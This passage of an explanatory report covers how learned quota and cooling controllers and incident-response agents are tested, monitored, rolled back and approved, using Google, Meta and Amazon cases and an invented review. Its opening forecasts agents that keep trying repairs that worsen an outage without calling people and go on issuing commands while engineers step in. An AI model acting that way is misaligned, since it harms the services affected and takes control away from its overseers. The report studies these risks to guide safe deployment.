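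Hochstein expects this to work for many incidents, but he worries about those in which the agents do not call anyone and keep trying repairs that make things worse. The people who step in would have to understand the original fault, which was already too complex for the agents, as well as everything the agents had done since. They might also have to counter agents that were still issuing commands. He thinks better models will make this harder, because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human.

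This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no example of such an incident. Google's design would partly address the risk. The Red Button would stop the fight if it still worked during the outage, and engineers could see from the investigation record what the agent had tried. But undoing those attempts may be difficult. Papapanagiotou and colleagues themselves warn that when dozens of software changes follow one another quickly, rolling back to the last good version can also remove important fixes. A long series of agent commands could cause the same problem.

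Bainbridge (1983) made the argument about skills long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person was expected to take over in an emergency. Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert operator may become a novice again after years of watching a screen. Yet taking over demands more skill than routine operation, because something is usually wrong. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace experience.

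An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer whom an agent calls during an outage doesn't have that time. A written record of the investigation helps, but it takes time to read and may focus on explanations that were wrong.

Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. Zhao and colleagues describe a new release of a payment service that gradually fills its memory. Restarting the service speeds it up for a while but doesn't fix the fault. An agent that restarted it every hour might keep the service within its service-level objective for weeks, and engineers would learn of the fault only when restarts stopped helping. Counting repeated repairs would reveal the fault sooner.

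Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training its operators, because they so rarely have to step in. Suppose ten engineers share 200 incidents a year, or 20 each. If agents resolve 90% of them, each engineer handles only the two a year that the agents could not solve. The first engineers to work this way can rely on what they learned before the agents arrived, but those who join later will have to set the agents' limits without that experience.

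Her evidence came from industrial plants and aircraft, and reliability engineers depend more on diagnosis than on manual dexterity. She also wanted a reliable automatic response, rather than manual control, for failures that develop within seconds. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Google is right that some manual skills, such as setting 48,000 quotas a day by hand, are not worth keeping.

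Engineers need to practise finding out which services are short of processor time when the usage feed is wrong, restoring their quotas, and deciding which other work to stop. Google's response to the London power failure supports this, since staff there now rehearse the manual emergency steps twice per shift.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The company could do something similar by leaving some routine incidents to people. If engineers took 20 of the 180 incidents that the agents could resolve, they would handle 40 a year instead of 20. The extra 20 would probably last longer than if the agents handled them, so they should be minor ones.

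## Testing and widening control in stages

Limits, monitors and fallbacks reduce the harm from a wrong quota, but a company also needs to know how often the controller will set one. Engineers estimate this in stages, letting the controller affect more of the live fleet each time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to the method, gives a typical order: tests on past data, simulation, shadow mode, a small canary, and full control only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback. Google's cooling system also made recommendations to operators before it took control.

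### Replaying past data

In a replay, engineers run old readings through the new controller and compare its decisions with what happened. A year of the invented fleet's data contains 17.5 million decisions, so a replay is an easy way to find crashes, illegal values and obvious mistakes, such as a deep cut after a reading of zero.

Replaying past records cannot show what would have happened if the controller had acted differently. Suppose a service had a quota of 130 cores and used 100, and the new controller would have set the quota to 90. The records show that the service would have been 10 cores short, but not whether callers would then have retried and pushed demand to 150 cores, because the service never ran with a quota of 90.

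A model trained on past data can have the same gap. In 2018, Lazic and colleagues tested this on a Google server floor, where the controller sets the fan speeds and water valves of dozens of cooling units. The existing controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed amount warmer than the water entering it. A model could fit data from those controllers well by learning that the two temperatures rise and fall together, without learning what opening a valve does.

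Lazic and colleagues therefore varied the fans and valves at random for three hours. They kept each setting within a range that past data suggested was safe, and limited how far it could move every 30 seconds. They then trained three models on different data and let each one run the floor for about a day:

| Training data | Amount | Cost of fan power and water |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes within safe limits | 3 hours | 110.2 |
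| Records of the existing controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| Settings that a model judged best at the time | 3 hours | 140.4 |

The costs are in the researchers' own units and cover periods when temperature and pressure were close to target. The model trained on the week of records cost 7% more to run than the one trained on the random changes, despite having 56 times as much data. Each model ran for only one day, but their cost ranking was the same in all four combinations of water temperature and server load. The best model saved an estimated 6% compared with the existing controllers when it had the same temperature target, and about 9% when it could regulate the air in front of the servers directly. The existing controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was low.

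Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a more extreme version of the problem in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Their model often ignored the settings it was supposed to choose and predicted energy use from the other readings alone. Its average error was still low because the old rules had rarely changed those settings. To detect this, they changed a temperature setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit in the model and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. A reviewer could ask for the same test on quotas. If the model predicts no extra shortages when every quota falls by 30%, it has not learned how quotas affect shortages.

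### Simulation

A simulator can provide outcomes that the records don't contain. Meta trained its cooling controller in one because an unfinished controller could overheat a live site. The simulator is a physics-based model of the building that calculates temperature, air pressure and energy use from the weather, the servers' power and the setpoints. Meta starts training from real past conditions, tries different airflows in the simulator and keeps the best choices as examples. Engineers can also simulate weather that a site has never had, or a data centre that has only just opened.

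In the live pilot that began in 2021, temperatures stayed within specification. Meta does not describe a control group, so other changes at the site may account for part of the savings.

In *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show why a learner should make its early mistakes in a simulator. They penalised a controller for overheating and let it learn for 50 simulated days, with one decision every 15 minutes. In the worst cases, it broke the 32°C limit more than 1,000 times in 4,800 decisions, sometimes by over 15°C. After first learning to imitate the existing controller, it caused no violations for three days. Violations began on the fourth day, as it tried new settings, so a three-day trial would have missed them.

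The Safari system predicts the temperature that each action will cause and corrects the action if that temperature is too high. Its predictions must be accurate in conditions that a well-run data centre never records. A neural network trained on safe operation predicted those conditions poorly, while an equation for heat flow, fitted to the same data, was wrong by less than 0.9°C on average. No comparable equation describes how 2,000 services respond when they run short of processor time, so a simulator for quotas would probably be least reliable during an overload.

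In simulation, Safari used 22.7–26.6% less total power than conventional control and had 94.5–99% fewer violations than a controller that only received penalties. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* describes a simulator that is updated with live measurements, with experts checking each policy before use. It reports savings of up to 4.09% in case studies on a real data centre's cooling system. The two studies used different baselines, but the gap between their savings is a good reason to wait for a live trial before counting simulated savings.

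### Shadow mode and advice

In shadow mode, the new controller receives live readings and records its decisions while the existing controller keeps setting the quotas. This exposes the new controller to late readings, new types of machine and shortages of processor time, which a simplified test may leave out. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to robot software this way. Shadow mode revealed an average of 17 cases of drift from policy and 8 of unstable retrying per run that isolated tests had missed. The retry faults appeared only with live timing, so isolated tests found none of them.

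For quotas, engineers can count how many proposed cuts the constraint service would have rejected, and examine the largest disagreements with the existing controller. But shadow mode doesn't apply the cuts, so it can't show their effects. In the earlier example, a service has 130 cores, a faulty usage feed and a 5% limit on daily cuts. Under live control, it runs short on the sixth day. In shadow mode, the real quota never changes, so the controller proposes the same cut to 123.5 cores every day. Engineers could have the controller track simulated quotas that fall each day, but the readings would still come from a service with 130 cores.

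When the controller advises operators, they carry out some of its proposals. Their corrections also reveal information the model lacks, such as a coming product launch. But the results of accepted advice look better than the controller's results would if it acted alone, because operators reject the proposals they recognise as bad. Google's 10% reduction in the time to bring incidents under control is such a result, because engineers could reject the AI-written hypotheses. Operators can check only a few of the 48,000 daily decisions.

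### A canary with a control group

A canary shows what happens when the controller acts without a person filtering its decisions. It needs a control group, a comparable part of the fleet that keeps the old method, because demand, weather and software change during a trial.

Luo and colleagues tested a learned cooling controller in 2021 on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each site had one cooling plant, so the old and new controllers ran on alternate days. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover, because the previous controller's effects could linger, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller used 9% less energy than the old one on the campus and 13% less in the complex.

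The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when there was little choice in how to run the equipment. They also grew during the trial, possibly because of more training data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. The model was retrained every day, so the result applies to a series of models rather than a single one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies this work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

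Alternating days would work less well for quotas, because when the controller frees capacity, the company fills it with other jobs that are still there the next day. The company could instead assign services to the two groups at random, but a control service may then run faster because a canary service on the same machine has given up processor time. Assigning whole clusters avoids this, but with only ten clusters, one unusual cluster could distort the result.

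*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer cooling trial in two rooms of a commercial data centre that served a Chinese video site. During 2024, the operator let the learning system control four cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. Over more than 2,000 hours, the units used 14–21% less energy per unit of server energy, with no temperature violations. They had previously used about 4–6% as much energy as the servers, so the saving was roughly 1% of the servers' consumption.

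Zhan and colleagues took a sound approach to widening control in stages, but their comparison of the learned controller with the old one was weaker than Luo's. For the short tests, they chose periods with similar server loads. In their longest comparison, the learned controller ran for 14 days and the old one for the next 14, so other changes between June and July could have affected the result. They tried riskier methods only on a test rig with 22 servers, where two of the methods saved energy but let the air get too warm.

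*ARGOS* (2026) tested learned controllers for data-analysis services on a busy cluster. The researchers froze each controller after training, so the evidence applies to a known version. They paired each controller's live trials with trials of a fixed setting. Nearly the same work entered the cluster in every trial, so they could attribute differences to the controller. They left out a third learned method because it had not beaten the fixed setting in earlier tests.

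### How long a clean trial must be

Suppose a controller makes a harmful error with probability *p* on each decision, independently of the others. Its chance of making *n* decisions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate with 95% confidence, engineers need enough decisions that a controller with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The quota controller's break-even rate, leaving large outages aside, was one harmful error in 24,000 decisions. Showing a lower rate takes 3 × 24,000 = 72,000 clean decisions. The third column gives the time this takes:

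| Services in the trial | Decisions a day | Days if decisions are independent | Days if each service's errors last all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (1%) | 480 | 150 | 3,600 |
| 200 (10%) | 4,800 | 15 | 360 |
| 2,000 (100%) | 48,000 | 1.5 | 36 |

The quickest trial exposes the whole fleet to an unproven controller. The safest uses 20 services and takes five months to reach 72,000 decisions. If the controller makes one harmful error, the trial must extend to about 114,000 decisions, which takes 237 days with 20 services. Even a controller that makes harmful errors at a tenth of the break-even rate has a 26% chance of making at least one in 72,000 decisions.

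Zhan and colleagues' system ran for 2,000 hours without a violation. It acted every five minutes, so it made about 24,000 decisions. By the same rule, that at best rules out a violation rate above one in 8,000 decisions.

Treating decisions as independent likely makes the estimated trial too short, because a controller that misjudges a service at 10:00 will probably misjudge it at 11:00 for the same reason. The last column assumes the opposite extreme, that a service's 24 daily decisions are all right or all wrong and so count as one observation. A trial with 20 services would then take almost ten years. The actual time needed is somewhere between the two columns, and engineers can estimate it by measuring how often one bad decision follows another.

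Faults that affect every service at once are harder still to rule out. A broken usage feed could spoil 2,000 quotas in an hour, so a day of operation counts as one observation, however many decisions it contains. By the same rule, 150 clean days show only that such a fault occurs less than once in 50 days. In the break-even calculation, a $10 million outage every 2,000 days used up half the saving. Ruling out that frequency would take 6,000 clean days, or more than 16 years.

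A trial also doesn't test conditions that did not occur during it. A day and a half in midweek includes no weekend, and 150 days from January include no December peak. A small canary can miss shortages that a full rollout would cause. If 20 services run short, they can often use spare processor time from neighbours with generous quotas, but that spare time is gone once all 2,000 quotas are tight.

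Engineers can create some of the missing conditions on purpose. During the canary, they can stop a usage collector, feed in a plausible but wrong reading, or move traffic out of a cluster at a quiet hour with staff ready to restore it. They should also count any quota below the lowest safe level as a harmful error, even if no user noticed.

### Testing agents on past incidents

Language-model agents act less often than a quota controller, and their actions vary more, so a live trial yields evidence slowly. Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that the results help decide whether a new version may be released. Each incident has a label that records the correct repair. Google grades the labels by how far it trusts them:

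| Grade | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| Bronze | A program that follows rules of thumb |
| Silver | A program whose confidence Google has calibrated against gold labels |
| Gold | A human expert |

Faulty labels distort the score. An agent that is right 95% of the time will match only about 86% of the labels if one label in ten is wrong. The score could also be too high if the agent and the labelling program make the same mistakes. Google therefore has experts review a sample that covers different kinds of incident, and uses their answers to estimate the agent's true precision.

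Another language model grades the agent's reasoning and use of tools. The final repair has to match the label exactly, including details such as which program to roll back and to which version, so an agent that only suggests "rollback" gets no credit. Exact matching also rejects a different repair that would have worked. It treats a needless restart and the draining of a second cluster as equally wrong, so a reviewer should ask to see the harmful mismatches separately. Because this is a replay, it cannot show what a different repair would have done.

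Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* by carrying out the repairs. They caused 11 types of fault in a test application of 41 small services and ran each repair in a separate copy reset to the same state. This produced 8,320 recorded decisions from 1,664 incidents. Their system could choose a repair, wait for more evidence, do nothing or call a person.

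| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Dai and colleagues' system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

A false repair is one that fails or makes matters worse. The option to hold back clearly helped, although the resolved incidents include those that people fixed. If the false-repair rate is measured against all decisions, as the resolution rate appears to be, at least 17.6% of the repairs the system carried out went wrong. That is close to the runbook's false-repair rate, so much of the gain may come from the system acting less often.

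Dai and colleagues trained the system to keep false repairs below 10%, but it also missed that target. They say their method does not formally guarantee such a limit. Their training data came from a simulated operator that chose a quarter of its actions at random. Real incident records contain few random repairs, so a company that trained on its own history would have less evidence about alternatives to its usual repairs.

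### When to widen, pause or reverse

The company should set its criteria before the trial starts. Otherwise engineers may fix a bug after each failure, start again and eventually get a clean run by luck. A controller exactly at the break-even rate has a 5% chance of passing one trial, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. For the quota controller, the criteria might be:

| Decision | Criteria |
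|---|---|
| Widen, from 20 services to 200, then 1,000, then all | The upper bound on harmful errors is below break-even. The saving exceeds that of the best simple rule. The trial has included a weekly peak and a planned cluster drain. The fallback has restored quotas under load. |
| Pause all new cuts | Readings are missing, a major incident is open, or the constraint service rejects far more cuts than usual. |
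| Reverse to the last approved quotas | Canary services miss their SLOs more often than the control group, any quota is below its safe minimum, or nobody can explain a harmful error. |

A pause leaves recent cuts in force, so engineers should use it only while they trust the current quotas. If they suspect that yesterday's usage feed was wrong, they should reverse those cuts. Even after the last widening, the company could keep 100 services on the old method as a control group. Without that group, it could not tell whether a later rise in shortages came from the controller or from the services.

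Some changes make earlier evidence out of date:

| Change | Stage to return to |
|---|---|
| New algorithm, new input or new training score | Replay |
| Same model retrained on newer data | Replay and shadow mode, then a short canary |
| New usage feed, quota system or type of machine | Shadow mode |
| Looser limits, such as cuts of 10% a day instead of 5% | Canary |
| Higher target load for the fleet | Canary, because the same error now does more harm |
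| New language model, tool or instructions for an agent | Past incidents, then human approval of each action |

Retraining conflicts most directly with long trials. Luo and colleagues retrained every day, and Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining every few months as conditions change. If the quota model changes monthly, no version will complete a 150-day canary. The company can retrain less often, or it can rely on limits that apply to every version and use the short canary only to catch gross faults. If it chooses the second option, it should not claim to have shown an error rate below one in 24,000.

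Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect traditional canary periods to become a bottleneck as AI increases the number of software changes, and they want automated health checks that run at machine speed. Such checks would detect a visible fault sooner, but they could not show how the system behaves at the December peak before that peak arrives.

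## Reviewing and approving a proposal

After a trial, people still have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to let the quota controller change live quotas, and for how many services. Operators rarely publish their internal reviews of learned controllers. The Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that the few organisations with experience of AI built for data centres are in no rush to share their results because they fear losing a competitive advantage. Most published review processes cover ordinary services and software changes, so a company has to adapt them for learned controllers.

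### Google's readiness reviews

Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the production readiness review that a team of the company's site reliability engineers (SREs) carries out before taking over a service. One to three SREs agree on a service-level objective with the developers, study the service's design and recent incidents, and work through a checklist written for that service. The checklist items include whether an update affects an unreasonably large share of the system at once and whether monitoring covers every failure that users can see. The two teams then fix the most important weaknesses together, the reviewers train the rest of the SRE team, and the developers hand over responsibility in steps.

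The SREs can refuse to take responsibility for the service, but this doesn't necessarily stop it, because its developers can keep running it themselves. In the basic form of the review, the service is usually already running when the review begins. Google considers this late start the main limitation of the process, and it also involves SREs in some projects from the design stage.

Reviewers of a quota controller need the stronger power to withhold permission to write quotas. Otherwise the developers could run a controller that the reviewers had rejected, and its mistakes would harm other teams' services.

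Each review of this kind took two or three SREs and typically lasted two or three quarters, and teams waited months for one to begin. If the SREs did nothing else, that is between 1 and 2¼ years of one engineer's time. At an assumed $300,000 a year per engineer, reviewing the quota controller would cost $300,000 to $675,000. The $3,500 a day that learning adds over a simple rule would repay that cost in about three to six months, but only once the controller ran across the whole fleet.

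Google also offers a shorter consultation, in which one or two SREs study a design for a few hours and then advise the developers. Google concedes that the advice has to be broad, since nobody can understand a system deeply in that time.

Google had a separate launch checklist, which dates from about 2005. The abridged version in O'Reilly's *Launch Coordination Checklist* covers machine failures, cluster outages and the launch's effects on other important services. It also includes "N+2 redundancy", which means having enough capacity to lose two units at once.

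That one item could remove most of the quota controller's benefit. For example, a service might peak at 100 cores and have a quota of 130. If the quota has to cover the loss of only one cluster in ten, the controller can cut it to 112 and free 18 cores. If it has to cover the loss of two, the lowest safe quota is 125, and the controller can free only 5. The company therefore needs to settle the margin before it calculates the saving.

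Google's current practice may differ from these accounts, because *Site Reliability Engineering*, the Google book that describes readiness reviews, has since appeared in a completely rewritten edition.

### Change boards and second reviewers

Many companies send important changes to a change advisory board (CAB), a group that assesses, approves and schedules them. Its members usually work outside the team that wants the change. They see a formal request, called a change ticket, and can reject or postpone it. DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations deliver software, warns that people so far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

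In peer review, a colleague who knows the software examines the change itself and can block it. This satisfies segregation of duties, a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve each change. AWS adopted a rule of this kind after the Kiro outage.

Both methods assume that a person can look at each change before it happens. A board that approves the quota controller is in effect approving 48,000 changes a day that none of its members will see. The board can more usefully approve the limits on those changes and the people and software that enforce them.

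### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. A briefing note for the meeting that followed described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to a Financial Times report republished by Ars Technica as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) says that senior vice president Dave Treadwell reportedly planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. A senior engineer could then have blocked such a change, but the reports do not describe what evidence that engineer would have seen.

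Amazon has publicly denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times's finding that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" was removed from an internal document before the meeting.

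A third account may partly reconcile the two. NDTV, citing internal documents reported by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "reset" for about 335 critical systems. Engineers changing these systems would have to get two people to review the change, record it in an approval tool, and use an automated system that applies Amazon's reliability rules. As described, these requirements apply to any change to these systems, whether or not the engineer used AI, so Amazon could have introduced them and still deny having special rules for AI users. It remains unclear whether managers planned the seniority rule and then dropped it.

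Selecting changes for review by the system they affect seems better than selecting them by whether AI was involved. In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed a tool's outdated advice, and someone reviewing the change might have had no sign that AI was involved. A rule based on how much harm a change could do would still apply.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers rely on the same information. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults independently, both will miss only 9%. But if they rely on the same outdated document, they will probably miss the same fault.

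Approval also offers no protection against changes that bypass it. According to the internal documents, the outage of 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders and followed a production change that had not gone through the formal documentation and approval process. To prevent such bypasses, deployment software has to reject any change without a recorded approval. The invented company's quota system should likewise reject the controller's writes once the controller's approval has expired.

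### Whether approval prevents failures

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined more than a million technology changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reports that change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected none that year. Despite the extra scrutiny, 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes and 1.5% of emergency changes, which go through a shortened review.

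These figures cast doubt on the boards but do not show that they are useless. Major changes are riskier to begin with, and a team may improve or withdraw a weak proposal before the board meets. The low figure for emergency changes may also be misleading, because staff may not record a new incident when one is already open for the same problem. The FCA suggests many boards act as "flight control", which would mean they coordinate changes more than they check them.

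The FCA found fewer failures at firms whose governance arrangements had lasted more than a year, and at firms that released small changes often. The main sample had only 23 firms, so either pattern could reflect other differences between the firms.

DORA's researchers found no evidence that organisations that require approval from outside the team have a lower change failure rate, the share of changes that cause failures. They also found that outside approval slowed delivery. They argue that when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which do more harm when they fail.

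The evidence comes from surveys of people who work in software. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) drew on almost 1,000 respondents that year, and the programme had collected more than 31,000 responses over six years. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes an earlier analysis of the 2014–2017 surveys, which also found no correlation between outside approval and failure rates. Octopus Deploy sells deployment software, so it has an interest in the argument.

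DORA gives a margin of error of 3% for the 2019 survey, but that covers only chance variation in who answered, not respondents misjudging their own organisation's failure rate. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because some companies set up a board after a series of failures. Suppose a board cut one company's failure rate from 20% to 10%, while companies without boards had a rate of 10% all along. A survey taken afterwards would show no difference between companies with and without boards, even though the board had halved the failure rate.

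The surveys do not prove that boards never help, but there is little evidence that they catch errors. DORA recommends peer review and automated tests for individual changes, and warns against treating all changes the same way. It would keep boards for coordinating between teams and for decisions that weigh business benefits against risk. Giving a program control of 2,000 services' quotas is a decision of that kind.

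Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that if AI increases the amount of code four to ten times, reading it line by line will lead to "reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping", though they give no measurements of fatigue. An engineer who spends 30 minutes on each of ten changes a day needs five hours. If the number of changes rises to 40, the same five hours allow seven and a half minutes for each. Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose that people review designs and policies instead, and that the AI agent that writes code be separate from the one that tests or reviews it, so that the two are less likely to share a mistake.

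People who distrust AI do not always check its work carefully. TechTarget reports a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which markets a code-scanning tool. Of the respondents, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project. A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally submitting a proposal with a known flaw and recording how many of them find it. It would have to ensure that these test proposals could not reach production.

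### How far operators trust AI control

The Uptime Institute asked data-centre owners and operators in April and May 2026 which operational decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI system. Donnellan and colleagues received 613 answers to this question, compared with 630 a year earlier:

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
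| Controlling equipment, such as choosing cooling setpoints within fixed ranges | 35% | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None | 6% | 9% |

More than twice as many operators would let AI analyse readings as would let it choose setpoints. The fall from 35% to 31% could be chance in samples of this size. The question did not specify the type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues think many operators based their answers on reports about consumer chatbots rather than experience with specialist tools. The survey therefore measures willingness and gives a reviewer no evidence that learned control is safe or unsafe. It also covers building equipment, so it provides little evidence about processor quotas.

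The same operators trust their data much more. On average, more than 90% were very or mostly confident in its quality. Yet Google's rightsizer outage and the London power failure both involved false readings. A review panel with these attitudes might question the model closely but accept the usage feed without testing it.

### Rules from outside the company

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. The Act's introductory text describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health, safety and property. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

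This class probably includes a learned program that decides when to cut power to overheating equipment, but not the quota controller, because that is meant to save capacity. Cooling controllers are harder to classify because, even if their purpose is to save energy, the Act's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property. The company should record its classification and reasons before approval, because the requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, logs and human oversight.

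The Act originally set most duties for this class to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The company's lawyers should confirm the date in force before anyone plans around it.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. In a data centre, that includes cooling and power but not processor quotas. The guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, check that they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely.

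Neither the Act nor the guidance sets a maximum error rate or a minimum trial length for a controller, so the company has to choose its own.

### A completed review of the quota controller

Suppose the quota team asks for shadow mode, followed by write access to all 2,000 services. The review panel consists of an SRE from another team, the engineer responsible for the quota system, and a representative of the teams that own the services. Any of the three can block write access. The director of infrastructure signs the decision and accepts the remaining risk. The company and the evidence below are invented.

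| Question | Evidence offered | Objection | What the panel requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does learning add to the best simple rule? | In a replay of last year's data, the controller saves $10,000 a day and the rule saves $6,500 | Usage records stop at the quota, so both figures may count unmet demand as waste | During shadow mode, give 40 random services a day generous quotas and compare forecasts with their use |
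| Which actions could cause harm? | A hazard analysis with 20 scenarios | The controller's developers did all of it | An SRE from another team repeats the part on feedback |
| What if the usage feed is wrong but plausible? | Each service has a minimum quota based on a load test, and a monitor reads response times from the load balancers | Three of the 20 services proposed for the first trial had their last load test over a year ago | New load tests for those three |
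| How much could one fault affect? | The first trial covers only 20 services | Two of the 20 support 300 others | Replace those two |
| Can engineers restore the old quotas? | A drill took four minutes | The drill took place at a quiet hour, with the usage feed working | Repeat it at the weekly peak with the feed switched off |
| Who responds at night? | The on-call engineers receive the alerts | Only the developers have practised the procedure | Every on-call engineer completes a drill |

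The panel also disputes the proposal's worst-case estimate of $1 million for an outage. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, 77 operators estimated the cost of their most damaging recent outage, and 19% put it above $1 million. Most of those outages probably affected far less than a fleet of 50,000 machines. The panel therefore uses $10 million. At that cost, even a very rare outage would cancel the saving, and a trial of a few months cannot rule one out.

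For this reason, the panel refuses write access to the whole fleet. It approves shadow mode, then a canary on 20 services, or 1% of the total:

| Term | Decision |
|---|---|
| Shadow mode | From 4 January 2027, for eight weeks |
| Canary | From 1 March 2027, for 150 days, if the team has met every requirement in the first table |
| Comparison | 100 similar services keep their present method |
| Limits | The constraint service blocks cuts of more than 5% a day and any cut below a service's minimum |
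| Reserve | Freed machines take only work that engineers can stop at once |
| Owner | The head of the quota team, by name, with a named deputy |
| Expiry | 30 July 2027. The quota system then rejects the controller's writes, and engineers restore the last approved quotas |

The company is running the canary for the evidence, since it will save very little money. If the full saving is $10,000 a day, the canary's 20 services account for about $100 a day, or $15,000 over the whole trial, and three harmful errors at $5,000 each would cancel that out. The reserve is also small, because the canary should free only about 50 machines if control of the whole fleet would free 5,000.

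One objection remains unresolved. The minimum quotas allow for the loss of only one cluster, so a service could run short of capacity if a second cluster failed during maintenance on the first. The director accepts this risk in writing for the 20 services because their owners have agreed and no critical service depends on them, but these reasons would not justify accepting it for 2,000 services.

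The owner must withdraw the controller and restore the approved quotas if any of these things happens:

- The canary services miss their SLOs more often than the comparison group.
- Any quota falls below its minimum, even if no user notices.
- Anyone finds a way for the controller to write quotas without the constraint service's approval.
- A monthly drill takes more than ten minutes to restore the quotas.
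- The owner and deputy have both left, and nobody has replaced them.

Any on-call engineer can also withdraw the controller without asking the owner. The panel must agree to any restart, so the team that wants the saving cannot decide alone that a problem is over.

The approval covers one version of the model. A retrained version must go through a replay, two weeks of shadow mode and a new decision by the panel. Clean decisions by the old version don't count towards the 72,000 the trial needs. If the team retrained after 100 days, it would lose credit for 48,000 decisions. The remaining 50 days would allow at most 24,000, so the team would have to ask for a later expiry date. A single harmful error would also extend the trial past the expiry date.

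### An answer that should lead to refusal

The panel might ask what would happen if the usage feed reported half of a service's true use. The team might answer that the model would detect that the reading was abnormal, since it was right 99.99% of the time in the replay.

The panel should refuse write access based on that answer, even for 20 services. The answer describes no protection outside the model, and the model's only information about usage would be wrong. The replay provides little evidence about this case unless last year's data contained the same fault. The 99.99% result is also not good, because the company would lose money at that error rate.

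An acceptable answer would name a separate measurement that would reveal the shortage, a minimum quota that the feed cannot change, the time needed to restore the old quota, and the date of the last drill. The team can still run the controller in shadow mode, because it cannot write quotas there. The team could use those eight weeks to build the missing check, feed the controller halved readings, and show the panel which of the resulting quota cuts the check blocks.
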